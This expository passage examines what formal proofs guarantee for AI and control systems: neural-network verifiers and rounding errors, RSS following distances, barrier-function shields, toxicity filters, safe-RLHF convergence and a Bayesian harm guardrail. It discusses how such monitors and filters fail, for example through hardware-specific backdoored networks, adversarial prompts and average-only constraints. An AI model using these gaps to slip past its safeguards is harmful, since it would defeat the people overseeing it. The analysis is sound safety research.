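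Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to verify the system's safety under very favourable assumptions. They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that followed all advice exactly and immediately, ideal turns, and an intruder that flew straight at a constant speed. They called a state unsafe if the two aircraft were at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart horizontally.

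Bak and Tran's method works backwards from unsafe states. It rounds positions, speeds and headings to a grid, so that the networks have a finite number of possible inputs. For each group of unsafe states, it then computes every state that could have led there one second earlier, given the networks' advice. It repeats this step until no earlier states remain, which proves that group unreachable, or until it reaches a state more than 60,760 feet out, where an encounter begins. When the method found a path to a collision, they refined the grid until they found cases in which the original networks, without rounded inputs, also led to a collision.

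So the prototype could satisfy a property such as "never advise 'clear of conflict' when an intruder is straight ahead" and still guide an aircraft into a collision under ideal conditions. This result applies to the early prototype that researchers use as a test case and doesn't show that any system in service is unsafe. Bak and Tran also proved that the version with rounded inputs is safe when the speed of the aircraft receiving the advice is restricted.

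### Proofs in exact arithmetic, networks in rounded arithmetic

Another gap is that most proofs about neural networks treat them as formulas over the real numbers, but computers run them in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds each result to a limited number of digits. The order of operations can therefore change the result. With three significant digits, for example, adding 4 to 1000 twice gives 1000, because each sum rounds back to 1000. Adding the two 4s first gives 1008, which rounds to 1010.

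Real computers keep more digits, but a large network adds up millions of products, and different processors and software libraries add them in different orders. The same weights can therefore produce slightly different outputs on two machines, and a proof that assumes exact arithmetic may not apply exactly to either.

Verifiers also round numbers, because exact arithmetic is much slower. Katz and colleagues monitored the accumulated rounding error in Reluplex and reset the calculation when the error grew too large, but acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness.

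Later work showed that such errors can invalidate a proof. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found inputs that violated the robustness claims of two verifiers. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) points out that they produced these inputs by changing synthetic images. It also found violations that started from unaltered test images and stayed within the distance a certificate had declared safe. Zombori and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, constructed networks for which a verifier gave wrong robustness results, although it would always be correct in exact arithmetic.

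A verifier can allow for its own rounding by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up. This doesn't cover rounding in the deployed network unless the proof also models the machine that runs it. A malicious supplier could build a network that behaves well in exact arithmetic but badly on a particular machine, and a sound proof about the exact version would not reveal the problem. The danger is smaller for an honestly trained network, because tiny errors change its answer only where two scores nearly tie. The difference between exact and machine arithmetic therefore matters more if the threat model includes the network's supplier.

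Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the same counterexample could break a property on one machine but not on another. The organisers of this annual competition between verifiers scored it twice, first accepting only exact violations and then allowing a tolerance of one millionth. With the tolerance, the number of main-track tools with at least one wrong or unsupported answer rose from three to five out of seven, because some of the newly accepted counterexamples contradicted a claimed proof. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, had no such answers under either rule.

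The organisers changed the rules for 2026 because a tolerance can make two contradictory answers both count as correct. They now run every counterexample in one fixed software environment. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) concede in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the closest cases still depend on the software and hardware used.

Ordinary bugs in a verifier are also hard to detect. *Testing Neural Network Verifiers* (2024) observes that most benchmarks have no known correct answers, so when a tool claims a proof and no other tool finds a counterexample, nobody can tell whether the claim is right. The 2025 competition included problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples, and a verifier that claims a proof on one of these probably has a bug. A small, independent program can recheck the proofs about seL4, but the competition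 requires verifiers to give only an answer, not a proof that others could check, so the whole verifier belongs in the trusted computing base. Kaulen and colleagues name checkable proofs as a longer-term goal.

### How large a network can be

Verifiers have improved greatly since Reluplex. The best ones run on graphics processors and combine tighter versions of the range calculation above with splitting. The ACAS Xu networks are still in the competition, but each property now has a time limit of 116 seconds, whereas some of the original runs took days. In 2025, α,β-CROWN proved 1,493 properties in the main track and found counterexamples to another 1,082.

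Each ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters (the weights and other numbers set by training). The image classifiers in the main track have up to a few million, and the largest network in the 2025 competition, the image classifier VGGNet16, has 138 million. Some of VGGNet16's properties are easier to verify than its size suggests, because they let only a single pixel change, which leaves the verifier a tiny region of inputs to examine.

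Language models use a design called the transformer. The competition includes a set of transformers that classify images, but these are much smaller, with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Their creators reduced the number of layers to two or three and replaced one standard component to make verification feasible. The networks classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The task is to prove that changing each colour value by up to 1/255, about one step of brightness, never alters the answer. Both VGGNet16 and these transformers were in the competition again in 2026.

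Companies rarely publish the size of their most capable language models, but Kimi K2, an open model released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters. That is about 7,000 times as many as VGGNet16 and 13 million times as many as the larger of the two transformers. A language model also runs once for each small piece of its reply, with its earlier output as part of the input, so a property of a whole reply could involve hundreds of runs.

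Recent improvements are far too small to close this gap. The α,β-CROWN team reports that a new technique more than halved total running time on one kind of control problem. NNV, another competitor, has a method that scales better to large networks but gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

### Why robustness has a formula and harm does not

Even a verifier fast enough for a language model would need a statement to prove. Local robustness is one such statement, and anyone can write it down without knowing what an image shows, because it refers only to the network's numerical inputs and outputs. Similarly, the rule against invalid memory access applies to every function, whatever its purpose.

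This convenience limits what a proof of robustness establishes. A network that gives the same answer to every input is perfectly robust, and a network that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign may keep making that mistake when the image changes slightly. The permitted changes also tend to be very small. One benchmark for robots that recognise objects indoors covers camera movements on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre.

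No agreed formula of this kind exists for "the model gives no harmful advice." To write one, somebody would have to define which replies are harmful, and that depends on facts that appear in neither the question nor the reply. For example, the same dose of a medicine may be right for an adult and dangerous for a child. Some researchers propose supplying these facts with a formal model of the world, but people would still have to agree on which outcomes count as harm.

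The safeNLP benchmark, which Kaulen and colleagues describe, shows how much has to change before a verifier can handle such a concern. Its stated motivation is the danger of chatbots giving harmful medical advice. The benchmark starts with sentences labeled positive or negative. Each positive sentence gets variants, made by altering characters and words and by having a language model paraphrase it. Another program turns every variant into a list of 30 numbers. The region X is the smallest box that contains all the variants of a sentence, and the property is that a small network, with about 4,000 parameters, classifies every point in the box as positive.

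A proof of this property covers only the small network. It doesn't cover the program that turns sentences into numbers, which may place a new paraphrase outside the box, or how people sorted the original sentences into classes. The creators suggest using such a network to screen what users send to a larger system, which writes the medical advice. The proof doesn't restrict what the larger system writes.

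A developer could instead train a second network to recognise harmful replies and try to prove that the chatbot never produces one that this network flags. That property would be mathematically precise, and a verifier could check it on small enough networks. But the specification would then define harm as whatever the second network flags, including its mistakes, so a chatbot could meet it and still give dangerous advice that the second network fails to recognise.

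## Proven controllers: safe following distance and barrier functions

Nobody can yet prove much about the large neural networks that drive cars. Engineers can instead add a small controller that overrules the network when it is about to do something dangerous. This controller can be simple enough to prove correct, but the proof must also describe the physical system, including the car's brakes and the road surface.

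### A formula for following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of driving rules from Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* because they thought test driving could never establish safety. Human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours. To show that a machine is a thousand times safer, a company would have to drive it about 30 billion miles, and start again after every software change.

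Their goal was that a car following the rules "will never be part of the cause of an accident". They did not promise that it would never crash, because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can do nothing to stop its neighbours from hitting it.

The simplest rule concerns the car in front. A following distance is safe if the rear car avoids a collision in this worst case: the front car brakes as hard as B, the rear car goes on accelerating at up to a for a response time ρ, and it then brakes at a rate of at least b until it stops. If the rear car's speed is v and the front car's is w, the minimum safe distance is

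d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − w² / (2B)

or zero if the result is negative. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the braking distance of the front car.

Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 6 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². The formula gives 15.25 + 80.1 − 56.25, or about 39 metres. The table shows how this distance changes when one assumption changes.

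| Change | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 39 m |
| The rear car can brake at only 4 m/s² | 79 m |
| The front car can brake at 10 m/s² | 50 m |
| The response time is 0.8 s | 52 m |
| The front car can stop instantly | 95 m |

If worn brakes reduce b to 4 and the software still keeps a distance of 39 metres, the cars will collide at about 18 metres per second (64 km/h) when the front car brakes to a full stop. The theorem is still true, but it assumes that the car can brake at 6.

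Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues divided a journey into episodes to prove that a car following the rule never hits the car in front. Before a collision, the distance must become unsafe. From that moment the rear car has to make the "proper response", which is to brake at b or more once the response time is over. By the definition of a safe distance, it then either stops in time or gets back to a safe distance, so every episode ends without a collision.

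### Blame and crashes

RSS also assigns responsibility for accidents. If the distance becomes unsafe and a driver doesn't make the proper response, that driver is to blame.

Some public descriptions of RSS make it sound stronger than this. According to Vision Systems Design's *Mathematical formula for autonomous vehicle safety developed by Intel and Mobileye* (2017), Intel claimed that a car in a "Safe State" cannot cause an accident "no matter what action is taken by other vehicles". Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model* claims that RSS can be added to any driving software and that the car "will never cause an accident". But Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that if the front car brakes harder than B, the proof no longer applies and the cars might crash. *Vision Zero* (2019), a follow-up paper, offers its safety guarantees for the case where all road users comply with RSS.

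These statements are compatible only because "cause" has a technical meaning. If the front car brakes harder than B, the rear car may hit it, but the rear car is not at fault under RSS if it kept the required distance and responded properly. The value of B therefore determines both how much room the car leaves and who is at fault if that is not enough. A manufacturer that chose a low B could let its cars follow more closely and crash more often without being at fault for any of the extra crashes. This is a good reason for somebody else to choose B, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues ask regulators to set the parameters. They also explain that regulators can't choose a very high B, because cars would then have to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, and traffic could not flow normally.

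Whether a car is blamed for a crash depends on how blame is defined. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a program that generates simulated collisions to test a self-driving car. The car could have prevented 97.1% of them according to RSS, but 88.7% and 79.7% according to two other models of how a driver should react. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) points out that RSS can also assign responsibility badly when a car helps other road users by departing from the proper response.

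### Choosing the numbers

Regulators already write such numbers into law. Slides from SIP-adus, a Japanese research programme on automated driving, show a UN rule for systems that keep a car in its lane. If another vehicle cuts in, the system must avoid a collision whenever the time left before impact is more than

closing speed / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

At a closing speed of 12 metres per second, this comes to 1.35 seconds. The 6 is a braking rate in m/s². *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* explains that UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2021, uses driver models to determine which crashes a system must prevent.

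The models differ in how hard they assume a driver brakes. One of the four in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) allows braking of up to 7.59 m/s², while another allows only gentle braking. Raising b from 6 to 7.59 m/s² in the example above would reduce the safe distance from 39 to 22 metres.

Developers can also estimate the parameters from data. *SafeCast* (2025), a system that predicts how other vehicles will move, uses a response time of 0.8 seconds on highways and infers braking limits from recorded driving. Such estimates suit prediction but are a poor basis for a worst-case guarantee, because a driver who has braked gently all day can still brake at full force.

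### What outside checks found

*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) is the most detailed check of the formula. Koopman, Osyk and Weast confirmed that the formula works in common situations but found that it misses some collisions. Their check was not fully independent, because Intel paid for the research and employed Weast.

The formula compares only where the two cars come to rest. If the rear car has better brakes, it can hit the front car while both are still moving, even though its calculated stopping point is behind the front car's. Suppose the rear car travels at 30 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s², while the front car travels at 20 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s². With the same response time and acceleration as before, the formula gives 25.3 metres. But at that distance the cars collide after about three seconds, and the rear car needs 26.9 metres to avoid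 a collision.

The original proof assumes that the rear car brakes less hard than the front car, but this condition appears in the middle of the proof and not in the statement of the result. An engineer who copied only the formula would not know about it. Koopman and colleagues added a term for the case the proof leaves out.

A proof checker would have rejected that step without the condition. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a computer-checked proof of RSS for cars travelling one behind the other. The proof was done in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions. The researchers also translated the model into Python code in a way that preserves the proof, and used monitors to detect when a simulated car stopped behaving like the model.

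Koopman and colleagues were more worried about the numbers in the formula. How hard a car can brake depends on its tyres, the road surface and the slope. It can brake less hard in a bend, because the tyres use some of their grip to turn the car. Brakes also weaken when they overheat. Weather reports give average conditions, but a stop depends on the road directly under the tyres. The front car may brake on a cleared track through snow while the car behind, slightly to one side, is on ice.

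These differences are far too large for a safety margin to cover. Koopman and colleagues calculated that two cars travelling at 25 metres per second need a safe distance of about 40 metres on a good road, but about 695 metres if the rear car is on ice and the front car is on a good surface. Always allowing for ice would be safe, but nobody would want to use a car that kept such a long distance.

They proposed dividing driving conditions into many small categories, such as flat dry road or icy hill, and proving a safe distance for each. The proofs stay exact, and the only uncertainty is whether the car has picked the right category. They accept that this may look like "shuffling uncertainty around", but it is still an improvement because engineers can measure how often a car mistakes ice for wet road, whereas a single proof with one fixed braking rate gives them nothing to measure.

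### Barrier functions

RSS is specific to driving. Control barrier functions apply the same kind of reasoning to any system whose motion engineers can describe with equations. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, give the standard definition. The state x of the system changes according to

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u

where u is the control input, f describes what the system does by itself and g describes how the input affects it. The designer chooses a function h that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. It is a control barrier function if, in every safe state, some input satisfies

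dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. A controller that always chooses such an input never leaves the safe set. Far from the edge, h may fall quickly. As h gets smaller, it has to fall more slowly, and at h = 0 it may not fall at all. If α(h) = kh for some positive number k, for instance, h can never be less than h(0)e^(−kt), which is positive whenever the system starts inside the safe set.

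Take a car that approaches a stationary obstacle at speed v, from a distance d, with brakes that can slow it by up to 6 m/s². A suitable function is

h = d − v² / (2 × 6)

which is the distance left over after a full stop. If the car brakes at rate u, then dh/dt = −v(1 − u/6). At h = 0, full braking gives dh/dt = 0, so the condition can always be met. The more obvious choice, h = d, would not work, because a car that is still moving at d = 0 has already hit the obstacle and no braking can prevent it.

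The result depends on four assumptions about the car, all of which belong in Jackson's E, the assertions about the environment:

- **Known dynamics.** The equations must describe how the car really responds. Rain, a slope or a heavy load changes the response.
- **Accurate state.** At 20 metres per second the car needs 33.3 metres to stop. If a sensor reads 35 metres when the true distance is 32, the controller calculates that h is positive when it is already negative.
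- **Enough actuator authority.** The brakes must be able to deliver what the condition demands. If they manage only 4 m/s², h falls at a third of the car's speed even under full braking, and the car leaves the safe set.
- **A safe start.** If a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead of a car at 20 metres per second, h is negative from the beginning and the theorem promises nothing.

The theorem also assumes that the controller adjusts its input continuously, while a computer does so at intervals. Designers can allow for the delay with a margin, but they have to calculate how large it must be.

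### Shielding a learned policy

A barrier condition can protect people from a neural network that nobody has verified. Shielding means putting a check between a learned policy, which is the program that chooses the actions, and the machinery that carries them out. The policy proposes an input u₀. If it satisfies the barrier condition, the shield lets it through, and otherwise the shield substitutes the nearest input that does:

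minimise ‖u − u₀‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

In the example, let α(h) = 0.5h. At 20 metres per second and 80 metres from the obstacle, the condition only forbids accelerating at more than 1 m/s². At the same speed and 40 metres away, h is 6.7 and the condition requires braking at 5 m/s² or more. If the policy proposes braking at 2 m/s², the shield raises it to 5 m/s².

The proof doesn't depend on the policy's weights, so it holds equally well for a network with a trillion parameters or one that an attacker has trained to cause crashes. This is a great advantage over the methods that Katz and colleagues and their successors apply to the network itself. But the shield is a reference monitor for physical actions, so every command must go through it and the policy must not be able to alter it.

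The weak point is usually the information that the shield receives. In a self-driving car, neural networks also interpret the camera images, and if they miss a lorry, the shield will calculate that the road is clear. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues address sensing with a separate probabilistic argument, which relies on at least two independent systems that can each detect an object. They aim for one fatality per billion hours and say that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough to validate this. So few hours are enough only if the systems fail independently. In that case, two systems that each fail once in 30,000 hours will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. If fog or low sun affects both, they will fail together more often.

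In tests, protected policies commit fewer safety violations but still commit some. *CoSafe* (2026) describes a safety layer for learned driving policies that reduced violations by 87.8%.

Chandra, Navneet and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Urban Traffic Control via Uncertainty-Aware Conformal Prediction and World-Model Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller for city traffic and gave it "Lyapunov stability certificates". A Lyapunov function measures how far a system is from a desired state, and the certificate requires it to fall at each step. The controller achieved a safety rate of 95.2%, compared with 69% for a standard learning method, but a reader who sees the word "certificate" would probably not expect a failure rate of nearly 5%. The certificate applies to predictions from a learned model of the traffic, and the researchers checked that model by its average error on test data,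 which doesn't limit its worst error. Their check is still a real improvement on earlier work, which they criticise because its assumptions "are rarely verified empirically". Their safety limits are also averages, such as a mean queue of at most 50 vehicles.

*Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) surveys similar designs in which a language model supervises a physical system such as a power grid. The model changes goals and limits every few seconds or minutes, its outputs pass through safety filters, and a conventional controller keeps the system stable from one millisecond to the next. Du and Chan found that formal stability proofs for these combinations are largely missing. They offer a template for such a proof, which treats the model's mistakes as random errors that are rarely large. This assumption may be reasonable for ordinary mistakes, but someone who can write part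 of the model's input could cause large errors on purpose.

### A barrier for language-model text

Singh and colleagues apply barrier functions to the language model's own text. They treat the layers of a transformer as if they were moments in time. As the text passes through the layers, the numbers that represent each token (a word or part of a word) change, much as a car's position changes on a road. A classifier gives the last token a toxicity score, and

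h = threshold − toxicity score

The control input u adjusts the numbers that represent the first token, which influence the last token through the network. An earlier filter by other researchers kept h from becoming negative. Singh and colleagues wanted to keep h above a positive margin, so that small errors would not push the text over the threshold.

For a car, h is easy to define but the dynamics are uncertain. For a language model, the dynamics are mostly known, because the developer has every weight, but h is harder to define. It measures only what the classifier scores, so a reply could pass and still give dangerous advice, as with the chatbot in the last section.

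The dynamics are also inexact, because the theorem describes an idealised transformer with continuous depth and leaves out the separate layers, rounding and random choice of words in real models. The theorem also requires a smooth classifier, and many classifiers are not smooth. A developer can substitute a smooth approximation, but then has to subtract its largest difference from the original classifier from the margin.

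The guarantee excludes some prompts from the start. In the simulations, the threshold was 0.5 and the margin 0.1, so a prompt with an initial score of 0.4 or more does not qualify. A prompt between 0.2 and 0.4 qualifies only if the score is already falling fast enough. A toxicity filter matters most for the excluded prompts. A system could identify them before generating any text and refuse to answer, but Singh and colleagues don't address what to do with them.

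The theorem also assumes that the filter can change the first token by any amount. In some states the first token has almost no influence on the score, and the necessary correction grows without limit. As with the weak brakes, if the input has a maximum size, there may be no correction that works, and Singh and colleagues claim no guarantee for that case.

They tested the filter on a transformer with two tokens and a single attention head (the component that lets one token influence another). Each token was a point on a circle, and the "toxicity" of the last token depended on its direction. The experiment involved no text, and they state that it supports no claim about deployed language models.

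In 150 trials without disturbances, the score never crossed the threshold but broke the margin in two (1.3%). Singh and colleagues suggest, but haven't confirmed, that this happened because the computer works in discrete time steps, which the theorem doesn't cover. They also added disturbances that an adversary might choose. At the smaller of the two disturbance sizes they tabulate, the score broke the margin in 42% of trials and crossed the threshold in 18%, compared with 55% for the earlier filter. At twice that size, it crossed the threshold in 65% of trials, compared with 78% for the earlier filter.

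The new filter kept the score much further from the threshold in undisturbed trials, but its average input was 56 times as large as the earlier filter's. In a real model, changing the first token that much could make the reply incoherent. A developer would then have to limit the input, and the theorem would no longer apply.

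## Theorems about learning: when convergence is presented as safety

A shield limits what a learned system can do, whatever it has learned. Researchers also prove theorems about the learning itself. Some of their papers have "safe" in the title but prove only convergence towards a target. A few lines of arithmetic are enough to show that a process can converge and still do harm.

### Convergence without safety

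Suppose a motor moves a robot arm towards a target position of 1, and the arm's position y obeys

y″ + 2ζωy′ + ω²y = ω²

Engineers call this a second-order system because the equation includes the acceleration y″. The number ω sets how fast the arm responds, and the damping ratio ζ sets how quickly its swings die away. For any ζ above 0, the arm converges to 1. But if it starts at rest at 0 and ζ is less than 1, it first overshoots to a peak of

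1 + e^(−πζ/√(1 − ζ²))

With a damping ratio of ζ = 0.2, the arm's position peaks at about 1.53. The arm would hit a person standing at 1.2 on its first swing, although it would have settled at 1. Keeping the peak below 1.2 requires a damping ratio of at least about 0.46. An engineer can find that number only by studying the arm's path as well as its final position.

Theorems about learning algorithms often limit how fast mistakes accumulate. If a learner breaks a rule √T times in T steps, its violation rate is 1/√T, which approaches zero as T grows. The total number of violations still rises, from 1,000 after a million steps to 10,000 after 100 million. That may be acceptable in a program that recommends films, but not in one that controls an infusion pump.

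A system can also converge to the wrong target. A thermostat whose sensor reads 3 degrees too low will keep the room 3 degrees too warm, and a better controller will only bring the room to that temperature sooner. AI developers face the same problem when they train a model to maximise a learned score that stands in for what they want. Better training brings the model closer to the highest possible score, even where the scoring is wrong.

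### A "safe" language model that gives the unsafe answer 30% of the time

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies, a second network learns from these comparisons to score replies, and training adjusts the language model so that its replies score higher. "Safe" versions of RLHF use separate scores for helpfulness and safety.

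Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, proved a convergence theorem for this kind of training. With one score of each kind, the problem is

maximise E[R(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)
subject to E[S(x, y)] ≥ 0

where x is a prompt, y is a reply and π is the model in training, described by the probability it gives to each reply. R is the helpfulness score, and S is the safety score minus the lowest acceptable average. E means the average over prompts and replies. KL measures how far the model has moved from the starting model π₀, and β sets the penalty for moving.

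The usual method gives safety a weight λ and trains the model to maximise R + λS, minus the penalty. The weight rises while the average of S is negative and falls while it is positive. This can oscillate like the robot arm, because a risky model raises the weight, the high weight makes the model overcautious, and the weight falls again. In the simplest case, where one player tries to raise the product of two numbers and the other tries to lower it, each step multiplies the distance from the solution by √(1 + α²), where α is the step size. With α = 0.1, the distance grows about 145-fold in 1,000 steps. Existing theorems generally cover only the average of all the models produced during training, but a developer releases the last one.

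Li and colleagues use an "optimistic" method to damp the oscillation. Each round first makes a trial update to the model and the penalty coefficient, based on the previous round's trial values. The real update then starts from the same point as the trial update, but uses the trial coefficient to update the model and the trial model to update the coefficient. Each is therefore updated using an estimate of the other's next value.

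The theorem has three main assumptions:

- Some model satisfies every safety constraint with room to spare.
- All scores lie within fixed limits.
- The starting model gives every possible reply a probability above some minimum.

Under these assumptions, and with suitable step sizes, the distance from the current model and Lagrange multiplier to the optimal ones is at most a constant times ρᵗ after t rounds, where ρ is less than 1. With one constraint, scores between −1 and 1, β = 0.05 and the step sizes that Li and colleagues suggest, ρ is about 0.984, so this bound halves roughly every 42 rounds. With enough rounds, the last model therefore gets arbitrarily close to the best trade-off between the two scores. This helps developers, who would otherwise have to guess when to stop an oscillating process. Violations during training also matter less than they do for a robot arm, provided that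 nobody uses the unfinished models.

The weakness is in what counts as the best trade-off. Li and colleagues illustrate their method with a single prompt and two possible replies:

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | −0.7 |
| Second | 0 | 0.3 |

If the model gives the first reply with probability p, its average safety score is 0.3 − p, so the constraint requires p to be at most 0.3. The starting model has p = 0.3, which is also the optimum. In the paper's simulation, the standard method fails to settle, while the optimistic method converges to this optimum. The training therefore works as the theorem describes, and the resulting model gives the reply with the negative safety score 30% of the time. This satisfies the constraint because the constraint limits only the average, so safe replies can offset unsafe ones.

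Safe responses to most prompts can also offset very unsafe responses to a few. A model that scores 0.1 on 99% of prompts and −9.9 on the other 1% averages zero and satisfies the constraint, even if the 1% are the prompts that ask how to make a poison. The average depends on which prompts developers use in training, but an attacker can send only the worst ones.

### Errors in the learned score

Li and colleagues distinguish between a true score, which they assume determines what people prefer, and a learned score, which a network estimates from people's comparisons. The theorem concerns the learned score. If that score is 0.2 too high on average for the final model's replies, the true average can be −0.2 while the constraint holds. Training may also increase the error, because it favours replies that the network scores too highly.

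Li and colleagues assume that the probability of a person preferring one reply to another depends only on the difference between their true scores. Adding 5 to every score therefore wouldn't change how likely people are to prefer one reply to another, so their comparisons can rank replies by safety but can't establish which scores are safe enough. Developers have to get a safety threshold from somewhere else, such as labels that mark individual replies as safe or unsafe.

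The exact theorem also assumes that training can set the probability of every reply directly, but in practice it can only adjust the network's weights. For that case, Li and colleagues prove convergence to a neighbourhood of the best model, whose size depends on the error ε in each update and on the minimum reply probability, p_min. One term grows with ε/p_min². With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and replies of 100 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible replies, so the least likely one has a probability of at most 10⁻⁵⁰⁰. The term then multiplies the error by at least 10¹⁰⁰⁰, so for a real language model the bound allows practically any distance from the best model.

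The proof for this case also needs a condition missing from the list of assumptions. Li and colleagues assume that the set of permitted weights is convex, meaning that the average of two permitted settings is also permitted. But one step of the proof requires the set of models to be convex, meaning that if the network can represent two models, it can also represent a third that answers like each of them half the time. Averaging the weights of two neural networks doesn't generally produce such a model. Koopman and colleagues found the same kind of omission in the formula for following distance.

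Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on about 27,000 prompts. They deliberately chose step sizes large enough to make the standard method unstable. Their method satisfied the safety constraint and achieved higher average scores for both helpfulness and safety. These results support their claim about stability, although the program they ran only approximates the algorithm in the theorem. The results are much weaker evidence that the replies were safer, because they measured safety with a learned scoring model rather than human judges.

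A stricter constraint would apply to each prompt separately. *Safety Game* (Nguyen and Tran-Thanh, 2026) describes a method that chooses among several candidate replies, one of which is always a safe refusal. For each prompt, it limits the extra risk compared with refusing, so harmless answers about cooking can't offset a dangerous answer about chemistry. But the method picks replies at random, and the limit applies only to their average risk. With a limit of 0.1, it could give a reply with an extra risk of 0.5 one time in five and refuse otherwise.

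The risk scores usually come from asking the language model itself whether a reply might be harmful. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh treat these scores as noisy measurements, and their guarantee holds only if the errors stay within a limit. They state this assumption explicitly, but someone still has to establish that limit.

### A Bayesian oracle

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a guardrail that estimates the probability that an action will cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. This is difficult because the true probability depends on which theory of the world is correct, and nobody knows that.

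The guardrail starts with a list of theories and gives each a prior weight, which says how plausible it is before any observations. Bayes' rule then updates the weights:

weight after the data ∝ prior weight × probability of the data under the theory

The updated weights are called the posterior. The simplest estimate of risk averages the theories' predictions, weighted by the posterior. Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right. A vote works well if the majority agrees with that person, but otherwise the committee may approve a disaster. To be sure of avoiding this, it would have to defer to its most pessimistic member. The guardrail does something similar but ignores theories that the data have made very implausible.

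Suppose an AI agent is about to run a machine in freezing weather. The guardrail has data from 100 summer runs, in which the machine failed once.

| Theory | Prior weight | Weight after the summer runs | Chance of failure in frost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine fails on 1% of runs in any weather | 0.78 | 0.975 | 1% |
| The machine fails on 20% of runs in any weather | 0.20 | about 3 in a billion | 20% |
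| The machine fails on 1% of runs in summer and on every run in frost | 0.02 | 0.025 | 100% |

The weighted average gives a 3.5% chance of failure, so a guardrail with a limit of 5% would allow the run. But if the frost theory is true, the machine will certainly fail. The summer data can't count against the frost theory, because that theory and the 1% theory make the same predictions for summer.

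Bengio and colleagues use a number α to decide which theories remain plausible. They rank the theories by posterior weight and keep each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the theories ranked above it. The risk estimate is the highest probability of harm that any of the kept theories gives. With α = 0.0005, the guardrail keeps the 1% theory and the frost theory, estimates the risk as 100% and blocks the run.

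The main theorem concerns how often this estimate is too low. If

α < δ × (prior weight of the true theory)

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is at least as high as the true risk, for every action and at every moment. In the example, a guarantee with 95% probability (δ = 0.05) requires α to be less than 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001 if the frost theory is true.

The proof relies on the fact that, if the data come from the true theory, the inverse of its posterior weight doesn't increase on average as data arrive. Bengio and colleagues compare this inverse to the price of a share on which nobody can expect to make a profit. The probability that such a price ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ, since otherwise buying at the start and selling at that level would be profitable on average. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's weight never falls below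 δ times its prior. Because that is more than α, the true theory then always stays on the list of plausible theories, and the highest estimate on the list is at least as high as the true theory's estimate.

This is a much better safety guarantee than convergence, because it holds from the first step and doesn't require the future to resemble the data. Bengio and colleagues also prove a result closer to ordinary convergence. It assumes that the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, which they call unrealistic, and shows that a cautious estimate is high enough after some number of observations N. The theorem doesn't specify how large N is.

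### The truth has to be on the list

Both results assume that the true theory is among the hypotheses with a prior weight above zero. If nobody had thought of the frost theory in the example, the weight of the 1% theory would have risen to almost 1. The guardrail would then have estimated a 1% risk in frost, and a million more summer runs would not have corrected this estimate, even though it would have looked very well supported. Bengio and colleagues mention that when the true theory is missing, their result for independent observations can be adapted to the theories closest to it. But a theory can predict the data almost as well as the true one and still be badly wrong about a harm that the data don't contain.

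One response is to include every theory that a computer could express. The prior weights must add up to 1, so most theories would have extremely small weights. A common choice halves the weight for each extra bit in a theory's description. A true theory 1,000 bits long would have a weight of about 10⁻³⁰¹, and α would have to be smaller still. The list of plausible theories would then include many absurd ones, in which harmless actions are catastrophic, and the guardrail might block everything. A larger α would allow more actions but give up the guarantee. Nobody can calculate the right α, because it depends on the prior weight of the true theory, and nobody knows which theory is true.

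Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution first among their open problems. They suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour to the system. In the example, testing the machine in frost under controlled conditions would soon eliminate one of the two remaining theories.

The experiment shows the same trade-off. An agent chooses repeatedly among ten options, each with ten features. A hidden list determines which features earn a reward, and a reward above a certain limit causes an explosion that ends the episode, so the best options are also the most dangerous. The guardrail starts by giving equal weight to all 1,024 possible lists, so the true one is always among its hypotheses. A guarantee with 95% probability requires α to be less than about 0.00005.

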